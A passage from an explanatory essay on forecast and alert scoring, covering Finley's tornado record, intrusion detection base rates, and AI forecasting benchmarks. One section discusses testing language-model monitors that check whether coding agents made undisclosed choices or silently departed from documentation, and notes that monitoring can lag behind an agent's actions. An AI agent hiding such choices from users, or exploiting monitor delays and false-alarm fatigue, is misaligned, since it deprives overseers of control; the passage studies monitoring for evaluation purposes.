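Finley also scores 52 out of a possible 100 on an older measure, which the philosopher C. S. Peirce proposed in 1884 in response to Gilbert's criticism. Peirce's score reflects a view common among forecasters, that a yes-or-no call deserves credit only for doing better than chance would at the same base rate. An evaluator who takes this view needs only the four counts in Finley's table and doesn't have to estimate how surprising or specific each claim is.

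### Three scores from the same four counts

Peirce's score uses two rates. The *hit rate*, H, is the share of events that the forecaster predicted, which was 28/51 = 0.549 for Finley's tornadoes. The *false alarm rate*, F, is the share of non-events for which the forecaster wrongly predicted an event, or 72/2,752 = 0.026. Then

Peirce score = H − F = 0.523

The *Heidke score* counts correct calls and subtracts the number that chance would supply. Finley warned 100 times and 51 tornadoes came, so random warnings would have been right 100 × 51/2,803 = 1.8 times. Random "no tornado" calls would have been right 2,703 × 2,752/2,803 = 2,653.8 times, for a total of 2,655.6. Finley was right 2,708 times, so

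Heidke score = (2,708 − 2,655.6) / (2,803 − 2,655.6) = 52.4/147.4 = 0.36

(Stephenson (2000), in *Use of the "Odds Ratio" for Diagnosing Forecast Skill*, prints 0.365, but the counts give 0.355.)

The Peirce score can be written with the same numerator, 52.4, divided by 100.1, which is how far a perfect forecaster would have beaten chance. The Heidke score has a larger denominator because Finley issued nearly twice as many warnings as there were tornadoes, so warning too often lowers his Heidke score.

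The third score, the *odds ratio*, compares the odds of a warning before a tornado with the odds of a warning at other times:

(28/23) / (72/2,680) = 45.3

This number is easy to misread. CAWCR, an Australian weather and climate research centre, explains it as odds of 45 to 1 that a tornado forecast would be a hit rather than a false alarm, but the actual odds were 28 to 72.

### Why constant forecasters should all score the same

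Gilbert's imaginary forecaster, who always says "no tornado", has H = 0 and F = 0. Someone who always says "tornado" has H = 1 and F = 1, and someone who warns at random has H = F on average. All three get a Peirce score of zero, on average in the random case, which seems right because none of them uses any information about the weather.

In 1992 Gandin and Murphy turned this into a formal requirement called *equitability*. Hogan, Ferro and colleagues explain in *Equitability revisited* (2010) that an equitable score gives every random or constant forecaster the same expected result and is a weighted sum of the counts. Accuracy fails badly, because always saying "no" gets 98.2% and always saying "yes" gets 1.8%. The score that Gilbert proposed fails too. It divides the hits by the total of hits, misses and false alarms, which gives Finley 28/123 = 0.23. If an event happens half the time,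 always saying "yes" earns 0.5 and always saying "no" earns zero. Stephenson reports Gandin and Murphy's proof that the Peirce score is the only equitable score for yes-or-no forecasts. The Heidke score gives every random or constant forecaster the same expected result, but it isn't a weighted sum of the counts.

An equitable score also stops rewarding forecasters for withholding warnings. Suppose Finley had withdrawn 49% of his warnings at random, so that he predicted as many tornadoes as occurred. His accuracy would have risen from 96.6% to 97.4%, but his Peirce score would have fallen by about half, because H and F would both have fallen by 49%.

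The odds ratio has a different weakness. If a forecaster issues only one warning all season and it is right, the odds ratio is infinite because there are no false alarms, even though the other 50 tornadoes came without warning. The same forecaster gets 0.02 on the Peirce score and 0.04 on the Heidke score. Stephenson answers that the odds ratio shouldn't be used in such cases because it can't be tested for significance.

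Equitability doesn't settle how freely a forecaster should warn. Suppose Finley had issued another 100 warnings in cases where the chance of a tornado was 10%, and ten tornadoes had followed. The scores would have changed like this:

| | Finley's record | With 100 more warnings |
|---|---|---|
| Peirce score | 0.52 | 0.69 |
| Heidke score | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| Odds ratio | 45 | 47 |
| Warnings that came true | 28% | 19% |

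On the Peirce score, a correct warning adds 1/51 and a false alarm subtracts 1/2,752, so one hit makes up for 54 false alarms. A warning therefore raises the expected score whenever the chance of a tornado is above the base rate of 1.8%. On the Heidke score, a forecaster with Finley's record gains only by warning when the chance is above about 19%. When the chance is between those two thresholds, a warning is expected to raise the Peirce score and lower the Heidke score, although both scores "correct for chance".

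Rare events also make all these scores noisy. Stephenson puts the standard error of Finley's Peirce score at 0.069, and nearly all of it comes from the hit rate, which depends on only 51 tornadoes. With the same rates and five tornadoes, the standard error would be about 0.22, no matter how many days without tornadoes the record contained.

### The share of alerts that are true

The hit rate is the share of tornadoes that Finley predicted. Someone who has just received a warning wants to know the reverse, which is how often a tornado follows a warning. For alerts, this share is the *positive predictive value*, and it follows from Bayes' rule. Take N cases and let q be the base rate. There are qN real events, and the system raises an alert for a share H of them, which makes qHN true alerts. The other (1 − q)N cases produce (1 − q)FN false ones. N cancels, which leaves

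positive predictive value = qH / (qH + (1 − q)F)

The effect of rarity is easier to see in odds:

odds that an alert is true = q/(1 − q) × H/F

An alert therefore multiplies the odds of an event by H/F. For Finley, H/F was 21, which is large, but the odds of a tornado started at 51 to 2,752, so an alert raised them only to 28 to 72.

The Peirce score barely reflects this problem. If Finley had given 144 false alarms instead of 72, his Peirce score would have fallen only from 0.52 to 0.50, while his positive predictive value would have fallen from 28% to 16%.

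In 2000, Axelsson, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, applied the formula to programs that look for attacks on computer networks. He imagined a small site with a few tens of workstations and one security officer. Its computers write a million log records a day. There are two attempted intrusions a day, and each affects ten records, so q is 20 in a million, or 0.00002. The formula gives:

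| Intrusions detected | False alarm rate | Alerts that are true |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 in 100,000 | 67% |
| 70% | 1 in 100,000 | 58% |
| 100% | 1 in 1,000 | 2% |
| 70% | 1 in 1,000 | 1.4% |

The last column changes greatly with the false alarm rate but little with the share of intrusions detected. Axelsson concluded that false alarms are the limiting factor for such systems. He also argued, in a passage quoted in Beznosov's *Intrusion Detection* (2012), that evaluators should compare false alarms with the number of intrusions they expect to detect, not with the number of false alarms that were possible. If the program groups the records into 100,000 events a day, a false alarm rate of 1 in 1,000 means about 100 false alarms for two real intrusions.

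The argument also depends on how many false alarms an officer will tolerate, because 100 false alarms do no harm if the officer checks them all. Axelsson assumed that an officer could tolerate about half of all alerts being false. He thought even this was generous, since research on power stations, mills and large ships suggested that most operators would have lost faith in the system at that rate. He admitted that nobody had run such experiments in computer security.

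### Measuring an alert in bits

Positive predictive value ignores missed events, and the hit rate ignores false alarms. In 2006, Gu, Fogla and colleagues, in *Measuring Intrusion Detection Capability*, proposed combining everything in one number:

capability = mutual information between alert and event / entropy of the event

The *entropy* is the average number of bits needed to learn whether an event has occurred. The measure is therefore the share of that uncertainty that the alerts remove. It is 0 if alerts are unrelated to events and 1 if they match perfectly. We have already calculated this score for Finley's forecasts, which provided 91 of an available 368 bits, a capability of 0.25.

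One of Gu and colleagues' examples has a base rate of 1 in 100,000, a detector that misses 10% of intrusions, and a false alarm rate of 10%. The entropy is

−0.00001 × log₂ 0.00001 − 0.99999 × log₂ 0.99999 = 0.000181 bits per event

An intrusion raises the probability of an alert from about 0.1 to 0.9. The average information over caught and missed intrusions is 0.9 × log₂(0.9/0.1) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1/0.9) = 2.54 bits. Only one event in 100,000 is an intrusion, and the other events add almost nothing, so the mutual information is about 0.0000254 bits per event. Dividing this by the 0.000181 bits of uncertainty about whether an event is an intrusion gives a capability of 0.14.

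Cutting the false alarm rate to 1% would raise this to 0.31, while cutting the misses to 1% would raise it only to 0.18. This agrees with Axelsson's conclusion. But the two approaches can also disagree. Gu and colleagues compare two detectors at the same base rate:

| | Misses | False alarm rate | Alerts that are true | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector 1 | 1% | 0.2% | 0.49% | 0.49 |
| Detector 2 | 30% | 0.1% | 0.70% | 0.34 |

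Detector 1 supplies almost half of the available information, although more than 99% of its alerts are false, because an alert raises the chance of an intrusion from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 200. Measured in bits, that is more than half of the way to certainty. The alerts are very useful if another program can check them with little compute, and much less useful if a person has to check them.

Gu and colleagues present the measure as objective, in contrast to methods that require the user to specify how much worse a missed attack is than a false alarm. I think the measure also assumes a relative weight for these two errors, but leaves it unstated.

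In 100,000 events that include one intrusion, Detector 1 gives about 100 more false alarms than Detector 2 and is 29 percentage points more likely to catch the intrusion. Detector 1 is the better choice only if a missed intrusion is worse than about 345 false alarms (100/0.29), which a site's owner may or may not believe.

### Testing monitors on equal numbers of good and bad cases

Developers now use language models to monitor AI agents. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, tested monitors that review an agent's work on software and decide whether it made a choice the user should hear about. They used three kinds of case:

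- *Unstated rules*: the code follows an important rule that the instructions never mention.
- *Silent changes*: the code departs from its documentation, although the existing tests still pass.
- *Real sessions*: the agent made a decision that a real user later objected to.

For each kind, the monitors received 50 cases that warranted telling the user and 50 that didn't. The table shows results for two of the three monitors when they used a method that organizes the evidence. The last three columns are calculated from the first two.

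| Monitor and kind of case | Caught | False alarms | Peirce score | True alerts if half of cases are positive | True alerts if 1 in 1,000 is |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna, unstated rules | 76% | 22% | 0.54 | 78% | 0.34% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, silent changes | 86% | 58% | 0.28 | 60% | 0.15% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, real sessions | 94% | 84% | 0.10 | 53% | 0.11% |
| GLM-5.3, unstated rules | 80% | 16% | 0.64 | 83% | 0.50% |
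| GLM-5.3, silent changes | 76% | 12% | 0.64 | 86% | 0.63% |
| GLM-5.3, real sessions | 54% | 16% | 0.38 | 77% | 0.34% |

The first row shows how much the base rate matters. In the test, 78% of the monitor's alerts are true. If only 100 of 100,000 cases were positive, the same monitor would raise 76 true alerts and about 21,980 false ones.

A balanced test is still a good way to compare monitors. H and F don't depend on the mix of cases, as long as the cases of each type resemble those in real use. The Peirce score and the odds ratio are calculated only from H and F, so they don't depend on the mix either. The ranking by positive predictive value also stays the same, because at any base rate the monitor with the higher H/F has the larger share of true alerts. A balanced test also makes it easy to spot a monitor that flags nearly everything. GPT-5.6 Luna's 94% on real sessions is the highest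 catch rate in the table, but its Peirce score is 0.10, close to the 0 it would get by always saying "yes".

The test doesn't measure the base rate, and the one in 1,000 used here is only an illustration. Important unannounced choices may be much more common in long coding sessions. If one case in ten warranted telling the user, 28% of the alerts in the first row would be true, the same share as for Finley's warnings.

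Fifty negative cases are also far too few to show that a monitor is good enough for rare events. Even if the monitor caught every positive case and gave no false alarms in the test, its true false alarm rate could be as high as about 6%, at the usual 95% confidence level. If one case in 1,000 is positive, fewer than 2% of its alerts might then be true. To show that at least half would be true, an evaluator would need about 3,000 negative cases with no false alarms.

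### Alerts in security centres and hospitals

Real base rates can be lower still. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements from one large security centre, where only about 0.01% of daily alerts, or one in 10,000, were linked to a true attack. The rate was this low even among events that a detector had already flagged.

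An AI system that screens such alerts needs a false alarm rate of about 1 in 10,000 for half of the alerts it passes on to be true, even if it never misses an attack. Requiring several weaker monitors to agree is a poor substitute. If their errors were independent, eight monitors with the rates in the first row of the table would all have to flag an event before most of the resulting alerts were true, and they would catch only 11% of the attacks (0.76⁸).

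Analysts who face too many alerts cope by suppressing whole categories of alert, skimming by severity, or relying too much on their tools' severity scores, according to a survey by Ndichu and colleagues. Attackers can exploit the resulting blind spots. AI screening might help, but only a small number of the survey's 87 core studies include evidence from real use. Most tested their systems on public benchmarks, simulations or limited data, so their false alarm rates may not hold up in practice.

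The survey recommends better tests, such as training on earlier alerts and testing on later ones, and measuring how much a filter shortens the queue at a fixed rate of missed attacks. For systems that rank alerts, it recommends scoring only as many top-ranked alerts as analysts can handle in a day. This seems sensible, because analysts will miss an attack if they have no time to read its alert.

Results from medicine look much better. Hauskrecht, Batal and colleagues (2012), in *Outlier detection for patient monitoring and alerting*, trained a program on the records of heart-surgery patients to predict which tests and drugs doctors would normally order. The program raised an alert when the actual decision was very unlikely for a patient in that condition and still looked unlikely a day later. A panel of 15 critical care experts judged 222 of the alerts. Between 25% and 66% were true, depending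 on the type of alert, and the rate was highest for the most unusual decisions.

These figures come from judging the alerts directly, so they don't require an estimate of the base rate, but they don't measure how many errors the program missed. Surprisal is also a limited guide to what deserves attention, because a doctor may have a good reason for doing something unusual. Even among the most improbable decisions, a third of the alerts were not useful.

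### True alerts that tell the operator nothing new

A true alert is worthless if the operator already knows what it reports. Suppose a monitor has raised ten alerts, two of them true, for a positive predictive value of 20%. The operator then runs a planned security test, and the monitor sends 40 correct alerts about it. The positive predictive value rises to 42/50, or 84%, but the operator has learned nothing from the new alerts. Padding a biography with obvious claims such as "X is a person" inflates its accuracy in the same way.

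The obvious correction is to count incidents instead of alerts and to leave out anything the operator had already approved or noticed. Sun and colleagues build part of this into their definition of a correct finding. The monitor has to reject any unstated rule that the instructions already cover, and in real sessions it has to check that the user didn't later approve the decision. An evaluator can make these exclusions when there is a written record of what the user has seen, but it is harder when the operator learned something from a colleague. A repeated alert may also still be useful to someone who has forgotten the first.

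### When false alarms are worth checking

The main objection to judging monitors by their share of true alerts is that some events are so harmful that many false alarms are a fair price for catching one. A simple *cost-loss rule* makes this precise. Suppose that checking a case costs C and that, if the problem is real, the check prevents a loss of L. If p is the chance that the problem is real, checking gains p × L − C on average, so it is worthwhile when

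p > C/L

For an alert, p is the positive predictive value. In the first row of the monitor table, where one case in 1,000 is positive, about one alert in 290 is true. Checking the alerts therefore pays if the loss is more than about 290 times the cost of a check. If a check costs $20, the loss has to be more than about $5,800, and a serious software failure could easily cost that much.

But a large enough loss also makes it worthwhile to check the cases *without* an alert. Here about one in 3,250 of those is positive. The table gives the total cost of three policies over 100,000 cases, with the cost of a check as the unit:

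| Policy | L = 100 | L = 1,000 | L = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check nothing | **10,000** | 100,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Check only the alerts | 24,454 | **46,054** | 262,054 |
| Check everything | 100,000 | 100,000 | **100,000** |

The monitor is useful only in the middle column. When the loss is small, the operator should ignore its alerts, and when the loss is very large, the operator should check every case regardless of alerts. A larger potential loss therefore justifies false alarms only up to a point.

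When L/C is 1 divided by the base rate, as in the middle column, the Peirce score equals the share of the possible saving that a monitor provides. The best policy without a monitor costs 100,000. This monitor saves 53,946 of that and a perfect one would save 99,900, so this monitor provides 54% of the possible saving, which matches its Peirce score of 0.54. At any other ratio, as in the outer columns, the monitor provides a smaller share. This is why, as Stephenson warns, skill doesn't guarantee value to any particular user. The rarer the event, the larger the loss has to be for the Peirce score to describe what a monitor is worth.

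Gu and colleagues object to cost calculations because the ratio of the two costs is subjective and hard to estimate. They also note that when the ratio is very small or very large, the expected cost no longer depends on the detector's error rates. They consider this a defect, but it seems correct, because if an operator should ignore the alerts or check everything anyway, a slightly better detector won't save any money.

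Their other, more serious objection is that the cost of a false alarm may not stay fixed as false alarms accumulate. In the example, checking only the alerts means about 22,000 checks, which at five minutes each would take one person about 46 weeks of full-time work. Someone who has found nothing in the last 289 alerts may not look closely at the next. If tired operators overlook half of the real problems, the loss has to be 580 times the cost of a check to justify the work.

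A late alert has the same effect. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for developers who use its models, explains that monitoring runs separately from the agent's work, so an action may be complete before the monitor identifies a concern, and stopping the request doesn't undo it. False alarms can also do more than waste a few minutes of reading, since the guide says there is no general way to resume a conversation that monitoring has stopped.

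A noisy monitor is most useful to an operator who would like to check everything but can't. An operator who can check only 22% of cases will catch about 22% of the problems by choosing at random. Following the alerts will catch 76%, even though more than 99% of the alerts are false.

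## Forecasts measured against what was already known

An alert only has to do better than chance, but a forecast of an election or an interest rate often has to do better than the probabilities that betting markets and forecasting sites already publish, which anyone can copy. A forecaster's measured skill therefore depends heavily on which reference forecast the evaluator chooses.

### Ten forecasts, several scores

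Suppose a forecaster answers ten yes-or-no questions, giving five events a 90% chance and the other five a 10% chance. Four of the first five happen and none of the others do. A betting market had priced the first five at 80% and the others at 10%.

The forecaster's Brier score is (9 × 0.01 + 0.81)/10 = 0.09, and the market's is 0.085. Four of the ten events happened, so someone who gave the base rate of 40% every time would have scored 0.24. The *Brier skill score* compares two such numbers:

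Brier skill score = 1 − forecaster's Brier score / reference forecast's Brier score

A perfect forecaster gets 1 and one who only matches the reference gets 0. Our forecaster gets 1 − 0.09/0.24 = 0.63 against the base rate, but 1 − 0.09/0.085 = −0.06 against the market price, so a user would have done slightly better by copying the price.

The ratio becomes erratic when the reference is nearly perfect. If the market gives an event a 2% chance, the forecaster gives it 5% and it doesn't happen, their Brier scores are 0.0004 and 0.0025. The forecaster differed from the market by three percentage points but gets a skill score of −5.25. The difference between the Brier scores is only 0.0021, which is one reason to prefer differences to ratios when the reference is a market price.

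In 1973 Murphy, who later wrote the history of the Finley affair, split the Brier score into three parts:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

We group the forecasts by their stated probability. *Reliability* is the average squared gap between that probability and the share of the group's events that happened, and lower is better. *Resolution* is the average squared gap between each group's share and the overall base rate, and higher is better. *Uncertainty* is the base rate times one minus the base rate, and depends only on the questions.

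In the example, 80% of the events that the forecaster put at 90% happened, and none of those at 10% did. Both gaps are 0.1, so reliability is 0.01. Both observed rates are 0.4 away from the base rate, so resolution is 0.16. Uncertainty is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24, and 0.01 − 0.16 + 0.24 equals the Brier score of 0.09.

| | Forecaster | Market price | Always 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 0.09 | 0.085 | 0.24 |
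| Reliability | 0.01 | 0.005 | 0 |
| Resolution | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0 |
| Skill against the base rate | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0 |
| Metaculus baseline score | 53 | 56 | 3 |

The forecaster and the market have the same resolution because they separated the likely events from the unlikely ones in the same way. The forecaster scores worse only because of overconfidence about the first five. Someone who always gives the base rate has perfect reliability and no resolution, so good calibration alone doesn't show that a forecaster knows anything about the individual questions.

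Murphy's split works best when a forecaster makes the same kind of forecast many times, as with daily rain. Merkle and Hartman (2018), in *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments*, warn that such splits don't easily apply to tournaments that mix topics and time horizons. If the group of 10% forecasts includes both a coup and a baseball game, the group's base rate doesn't describe either.

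The last row of the table comes from Metaculus, a site that collects forecasts from the public and runs tournaments for AI systems. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* defines a *baseline score* that gives zero to someone who says 50% and 100 to a perfect forecaster. For a yes-or-no question, it works out as

100 × (1 + log₂(probability given to what happened))

This score is I. J. Good's payment multiplied by 100, so repeating the base rate also earns points. Our forecaster averages 53 points, the same as the doctor who examined nobody would.

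Metaculus's *peer score* compares a forecaster with the others on the same question. It is 100 times the difference between the forecaster's log score, in natural logarithms, and the average log score of everyone else. If the only other participant had copied the market price, our forecaster would average −2.2 points. If a third participant then joined and said 50% to everything, our forecaster's average would rise to 17.3 with no change in their forecasts, because a high peer score is easier to get against weaker participants.

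Copying is a problem here too, because the site's combined forecast is better than most of the individual forecasts in it. Many tournaments therefore hide the combined forecast for a period after a question opens.

### How ForecastBench scores market questions

AI forecasters and people often answer different questions at different times, which makes their scores hard to compare. This problem affects almost every comparison in *ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2025). The Forecasting Research Institute runs the benchmark and sets new questions every two weeks. The human scores come from *superforecasters*, people with very good records in earlier forecasting tournaments, who answered one set of questions in July 2024.

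Each round has 500 questions. Half are *dataset questions*, which a program generates from sources such as economic statistics and Wikipedia. The other half are *market questions*, such as whether a human will set foot on Mars by 2030, which come from four forecasting platforms. On the main leaderboard, the benchmark's prompts include the market's probability, usually from ten days before the forecast is due.

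Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, in *How well can large language models predict the future?*, explain that they adjust scores for difficulty so that a forecaster doesn't benefit from getting easy questions. For market questions, they use the market's own Brier score as the measure of difficulty. The calculation has three steps:

1. Subtract the market price's Brier score from the forecaster's on each question, using the price on the day the forecast was due, and average the differences.
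2. Add the market's average Brier score across all the benchmark's market questions, which was 0.0769 in August 2026.
3. Take the square root, subtract it from 1 and multiply by 100.

On the 57 resolved market questions from their round, the superforecasters' median forecast had a Brier score of 0.0830 and the market scored 0.1003, a difference of −0.0173. Adding 0.0769 gives 0.0596, whose square root is 0.244, so the superforecasters get 75.6.

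Step 3 produces the *Brier Index*, which is 50 for someone who always says 50% and 100 for perfect foresight. Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds introduced it in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* (2026) because few people know what a Brier score of 0.086 means. They first described the index as strictly proper, then withdrew the claim after readers objected. On a single question, someone who believes an event is 70% likely would expect an index of 58 from reporting 70% and 70 from reporting 100%. This incentive to exaggerate shrinks as the number of questions grows, and the benchmark takes the square root only after averaging the Brier scores, so both measures give the same ranking.

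The superforecasters' market index fell from 80.3 in April 2026 to 75.6 in August, although nobody had changed a forecast. In *The Copier Line*, a forum post that analyzes the benchmark's data, Dominus (2026) attributes the fall to the quantity in step 2, the market's average Brier score, which rose from about 0.056 to 0.077 as more questions resolved. A rise in that score lowers the index of every forecaster whose adjusted score stays the same, so indexes from different months can't be compared.

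### The dispute over parity with superforecasters

In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems had become statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best system, from a company called Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for current information, and combines forecasts from several language models. It also ranked above the superforecasters on market questions, which the institute considered significant because they often require judgment about one-off events.

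A test of the hypothesis that Cassi's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate gave a p-value of 0.41, and the values for entries from xAI and Google DeepMind were between 0.14 and 0.16. These values indicate no statistically significant difference in accuracy, but they don't establish that the forecasters are equal. The institute warned that its comparison relies on a statistical extrapolation that grows less reliable over time, and it announced a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. The overall score gives market and dataset questions equal weight, so the superforecasters' 57 market questions count as much as their 521 dataset questions.

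Good Judgment published *Not So Fast* eight days later. The company sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the answer. *Not So Fast* objected that the benchmark compares steadily improving AI systems with a single set of human forecasts from 2024, made by people who worked largely alone and had little chance to update. Superforecasters normally discuss questions in teams and revise their forecasts. It also argued that some market questions, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, are really dataset questions.

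The snapshot objection is weaker for market questions than it sounds. The superforecasters' margin is measured against the July 2024 market and the AI's against more recent markets, so an AI gets no direct credit for knowing more in 2026. But this comparison assumes that markets were equally hard to beat both times. The teamwork objection is stronger because, if it is right, the benchmark underestimates what superforecasters can do in their normal working conditions.

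Good Judgment's other complaint was that nobody had examined whether the leading systems were just copying market prices. Bastani and colleagues had found in 2025 that GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the market prices in its prompts. On 26 of 122 questions, it submitted the exact price. GPT-4.5 was then the top language model on market questions, ahead of several newer ones.

The reply also summarizes a *Financial Times* test that compared an AI system with the market and superforecasters on US interest-rate decisions. The AI did about as well as the market, and in explaining its forecast for one decision, it wrote that it had "relied heavily on market-based trackers". Before the September 2025 decision, superforecasters held at 100% for a rate cut while the market was in the low 90s, and the cut came. This is weak evidence of better judgment, because going from 92% to 100% improves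 the Brier score for that question by only 0.0064.

### Professionals against bots on Metaculus

Metaculus provides a fresher comparison. It gives the same questions to a team of ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best bots, and hides the professionals' forecasts so that the bots can't copy them. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports these average scores for the bot team, where zero means a tie:

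| Season | Bot team against professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

If these scores use the same logarithmic scale as the peer score, the professionals gave about 22% more probability to what happened, on a geometric average, in the second quarter of 2025, and about 0.3% more in summer 2026. The summer gap had a p-value of 0.935, so the teams were practically level. In July, Good Judgment cited the professionals' lead "by a large margin", which fits the 2025 results but not the 2026 results.

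Individual professionals still did well, and four of the ten beat every individual bot in the summer. Combining bots also has limits, as a team of all 274 scored −12.08, far below the team of ten.

According to Metaculus, the professionals beat the bots on 64% of the 99 questions both groups answered in the spring, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins. Counting wins would show a comfortable human victory, although the average score was close to a tie.

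Even with the professionals' forecasts hidden, either team could look up a betting-market price on the same event. A tie therefore shows that the bots did as well as skilled people, but not how much information either team added to the public odds.

### What copying the price would score

ForecastBench's method makes it possible to calculate that missing comparison. A forecaster who submits the price from the due date has an adjusted score of exactly zero, which corresponds to an index of 72.3. But the price in the prompt was ten days older and less accurate, with a Brier score of 0.084 compared with 0.077 for the due-date price. Dominus calculates that submitting the older price unchanged would give an index of 70.93, and calls this the "copier line".

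| Market forecasts | Index, August 2026 |
|---|---|
| Always 50% | 50 |
| The benchmark's own models, without the price | 51.5 |
| The same models, with the price | 68.1 |
| Copying the price in the prompt | 70.9 |
| Copying the price on the due date | 72.3 |
| Superforecasters' median | 75.6 |
| Cassi's best system | 76.6 |

The second and third rows come from a matched experiment in which the institute runs its own models on the same questions with and without the price. Without the price, the models barely do better than someone who says 50% every time. Adding it improved 29 of 30 runs, by about 16 points in the median run, but the models would have done even better by submitting the price unchanged. On the main leaderboard, 204 of 273 entries scored no higher than the copier line.

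Dominus also tested whether each entry differed significantly from the market by repeatedly resampling the entry's questions. Of 527 entries with at least 50 resolved market questions, 442 did significantly worse than the market. None did significantly better after a correction for running so many tests. The post describes this as a comparison with the price that forecasters were shown, but the calculation uses the adjusted score, which is based on the newer and more accurate price. Some of the 442 may have done worse mainly because their information was ten days old.

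With 2,000 resamples, the correction was also too strict for a single excellent forecaster to pass. To count as a discovery on its own, an entry would need a p-value below 0.0001, but the resampling can't produce one below 0.0005. This made no difference to the result because the lowest p-value was 0.004.

That value belonged to Cassi's system, and the superforecasters had 0.017. Dominus argues that these two can fairly be tested without the correction because other people had named them before the analysis. This is convincing for the superforecasters, whom the institute chose for their records in earlier tournaments. It is less convincing for Cassi's system, which the institute named because it was at the top of this same leaderboard. Testing it again on many of the same questions doesn't remove the bias from choosing it for its high score.

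A low score relative to the price is also easier to get than a high one, because half the questions had market prices within 0.05 of zero or one. If a price of 3% is right, even someone who knew every outcome in advance would beat its Brier score by only 0.029 on average, compared with 0.25 for a price of 50%. The average entry did best relative to the market on questions priced near 50%, so its score depends partly on how many of these it happened to receive.

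This could have made the comparison with superforecasters unfair, since their questions came from one round and the AI entries' questions came from many. Dominus checked by adjusting for the mix of prices, using only entries that the test couldn't show to be worse than the market. The superforecasters' adjusted score moved from −0.0173 to −0.0179, which slightly favors them and doesn't change the result.

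The large number of near-certain questions also makes it harder to tell whether a system copied the market. Up to 67% of the forecasts from some anonymous leading entries were within half a percentage point of the market price, but a system that independently estimates a 1% chance of a coup will often match the market. The superforecasters also had access to the market price. One wrote, "I think the current market price of 36% is about right."

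### Information beyond the price

A forecaster can score worse than the market price and still have information that the price doesn't reflect. Suppose a market prices 100 events at 50%, and half of them happen. An overconfident forecaster gives 99% to 50 of them and 1% to the rest, and 60% of the first group and 40% of the second happen. The forecaster's Brier score is 0.39, worse than the market's 0.25. But a reader who learned to treat "99%" as 60% and "1%" as 40% would do better with these forecasts than with the price alone.

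*Incremental log-likelihood* measures this kind of contribution. Vaticinus Research (2026), in *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price*, applied it to ForecastBench's market questions. Vaticinus builds forecasting systems of its own, so it also has an interest in the subject. Its method fits two formulas to the outcomes:

log-odds of "yes" = a + b × log-odds of the price

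log-odds of "yes" = a + b × log-odds of the price + c × log-odds of the forecast

Each formula has its own values of a, b and c, chosen to fit the outcomes best. The incremental log-likelihood is the average log score of the second formula minus that of the first. Vaticinus uses natural logarithms, so the unit is the *nat*, which equals about 1.44 bits.

The overconfident forecaster contributes 0.020 nats per question. The forecaster with the ten questions contributes nothing, because anyone who knew the price could have worked out the forecast, which was 90% whenever the price was 80% and 10% whenever the price was 10%. Subtracting the price's Brier score from each forecaster's doesn't reveal this difference, and when everyone answers the same questions, it leaves their ranking unchanged.

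Adding a forecast to a formula never worsens its fit to past data, even if the forecast is pure noise. With N questions, noise improves the fit by about 1/(2N) nats on average, which is 0.002 for 250 questions and 0.018 for 28. Vaticinus subtracts this amount. The correction cuts the language models' average by about three quarters, from 0.0046 to 0.0012 nats. The superforecasters answered only about 28 market questions each, so their average loses more nats, but it falls by only about a sixth, from 0.109 to 0.091.

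The models' figure covers about 371,000 forecasts in 25 rounds, from July 2024 to May 2026. It is about as much information as a true claim carries when its probability was already 99.9%. It trended slightly downward from the GPT-3.5 generation to the GPT-5 generation, even as models improved. Vaticinus also fitted the formulas on half of the questions in the 2024 round and tested them on the other half, a method that needs no correction for noise. The result was −0.001 nats.

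The human figure is much less certain, because it comes from 23 superforecasters in one round. Vaticinus compared both groups on the same 56 questions to check that the superforecasters hadn't just had easier ones. On those questions, the superforecasters contributed 0.084 nats and the models −0.003. The gap is large, but its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.004 to 0.177. The paper's headline ratio of about 75 to 1 is even less reliable, since it divides by a number close to zero.

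The age of the price may explain part of the gap. Vaticinus reports a Brier score of 0.131 for the market on those 56 questions, whereas Dominus reports 0.100 for the due-date price on 57 questions from the same round. Adding a question can't lower the total error, so the two analyses must have used different prices, and Vaticinus probably used the older one. If so, some of the information credited to the superforecasters could be ten days of news that the due-date price also reflected. Models that couldn't search for news didn't have access to it.

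Vaticinus recommends publishing incremental log-likelihood alongside the Brier score, not in place of it, because incremental log-likelihood does not reflect overconfidence. The measure is also too noisy to rank individual systems. When the researchers split the questions in half and ranked the systems on each half, the two rankings had a correlation of only 0.09, compared with 0.87 for the Brier score.

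### Matching a price is not the same as copying it

These results are better evidence of how useful the forecasts are than of how the models produced them. Suppose a model reads the available evidence without ever seeing the market's price and forecasts 36%, the same as the market. It has reasoned as well as a crowd of traders, but its forecast adds nothing for someone who can see the price. A model can therefore reason well and still have an incremental log-likelihood near zero.

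The matched runs are better evidence about the models themselves, because they show how the models perform without the price. They scored 51.5 without it, so they were not independently producing the market's forecasts. Vaticinus found the same pattern in a similar comparison of 17 base models from the 2024 round. Adding the price to the prompt moved every model's forecasts closer to the price and made them more accurate. The models' contribution beyond the price was close to zero, at 0.0008 nats without the price in the prompt and 0.0028 with it, so their forecasts contained hardly any private information for the price to displace.

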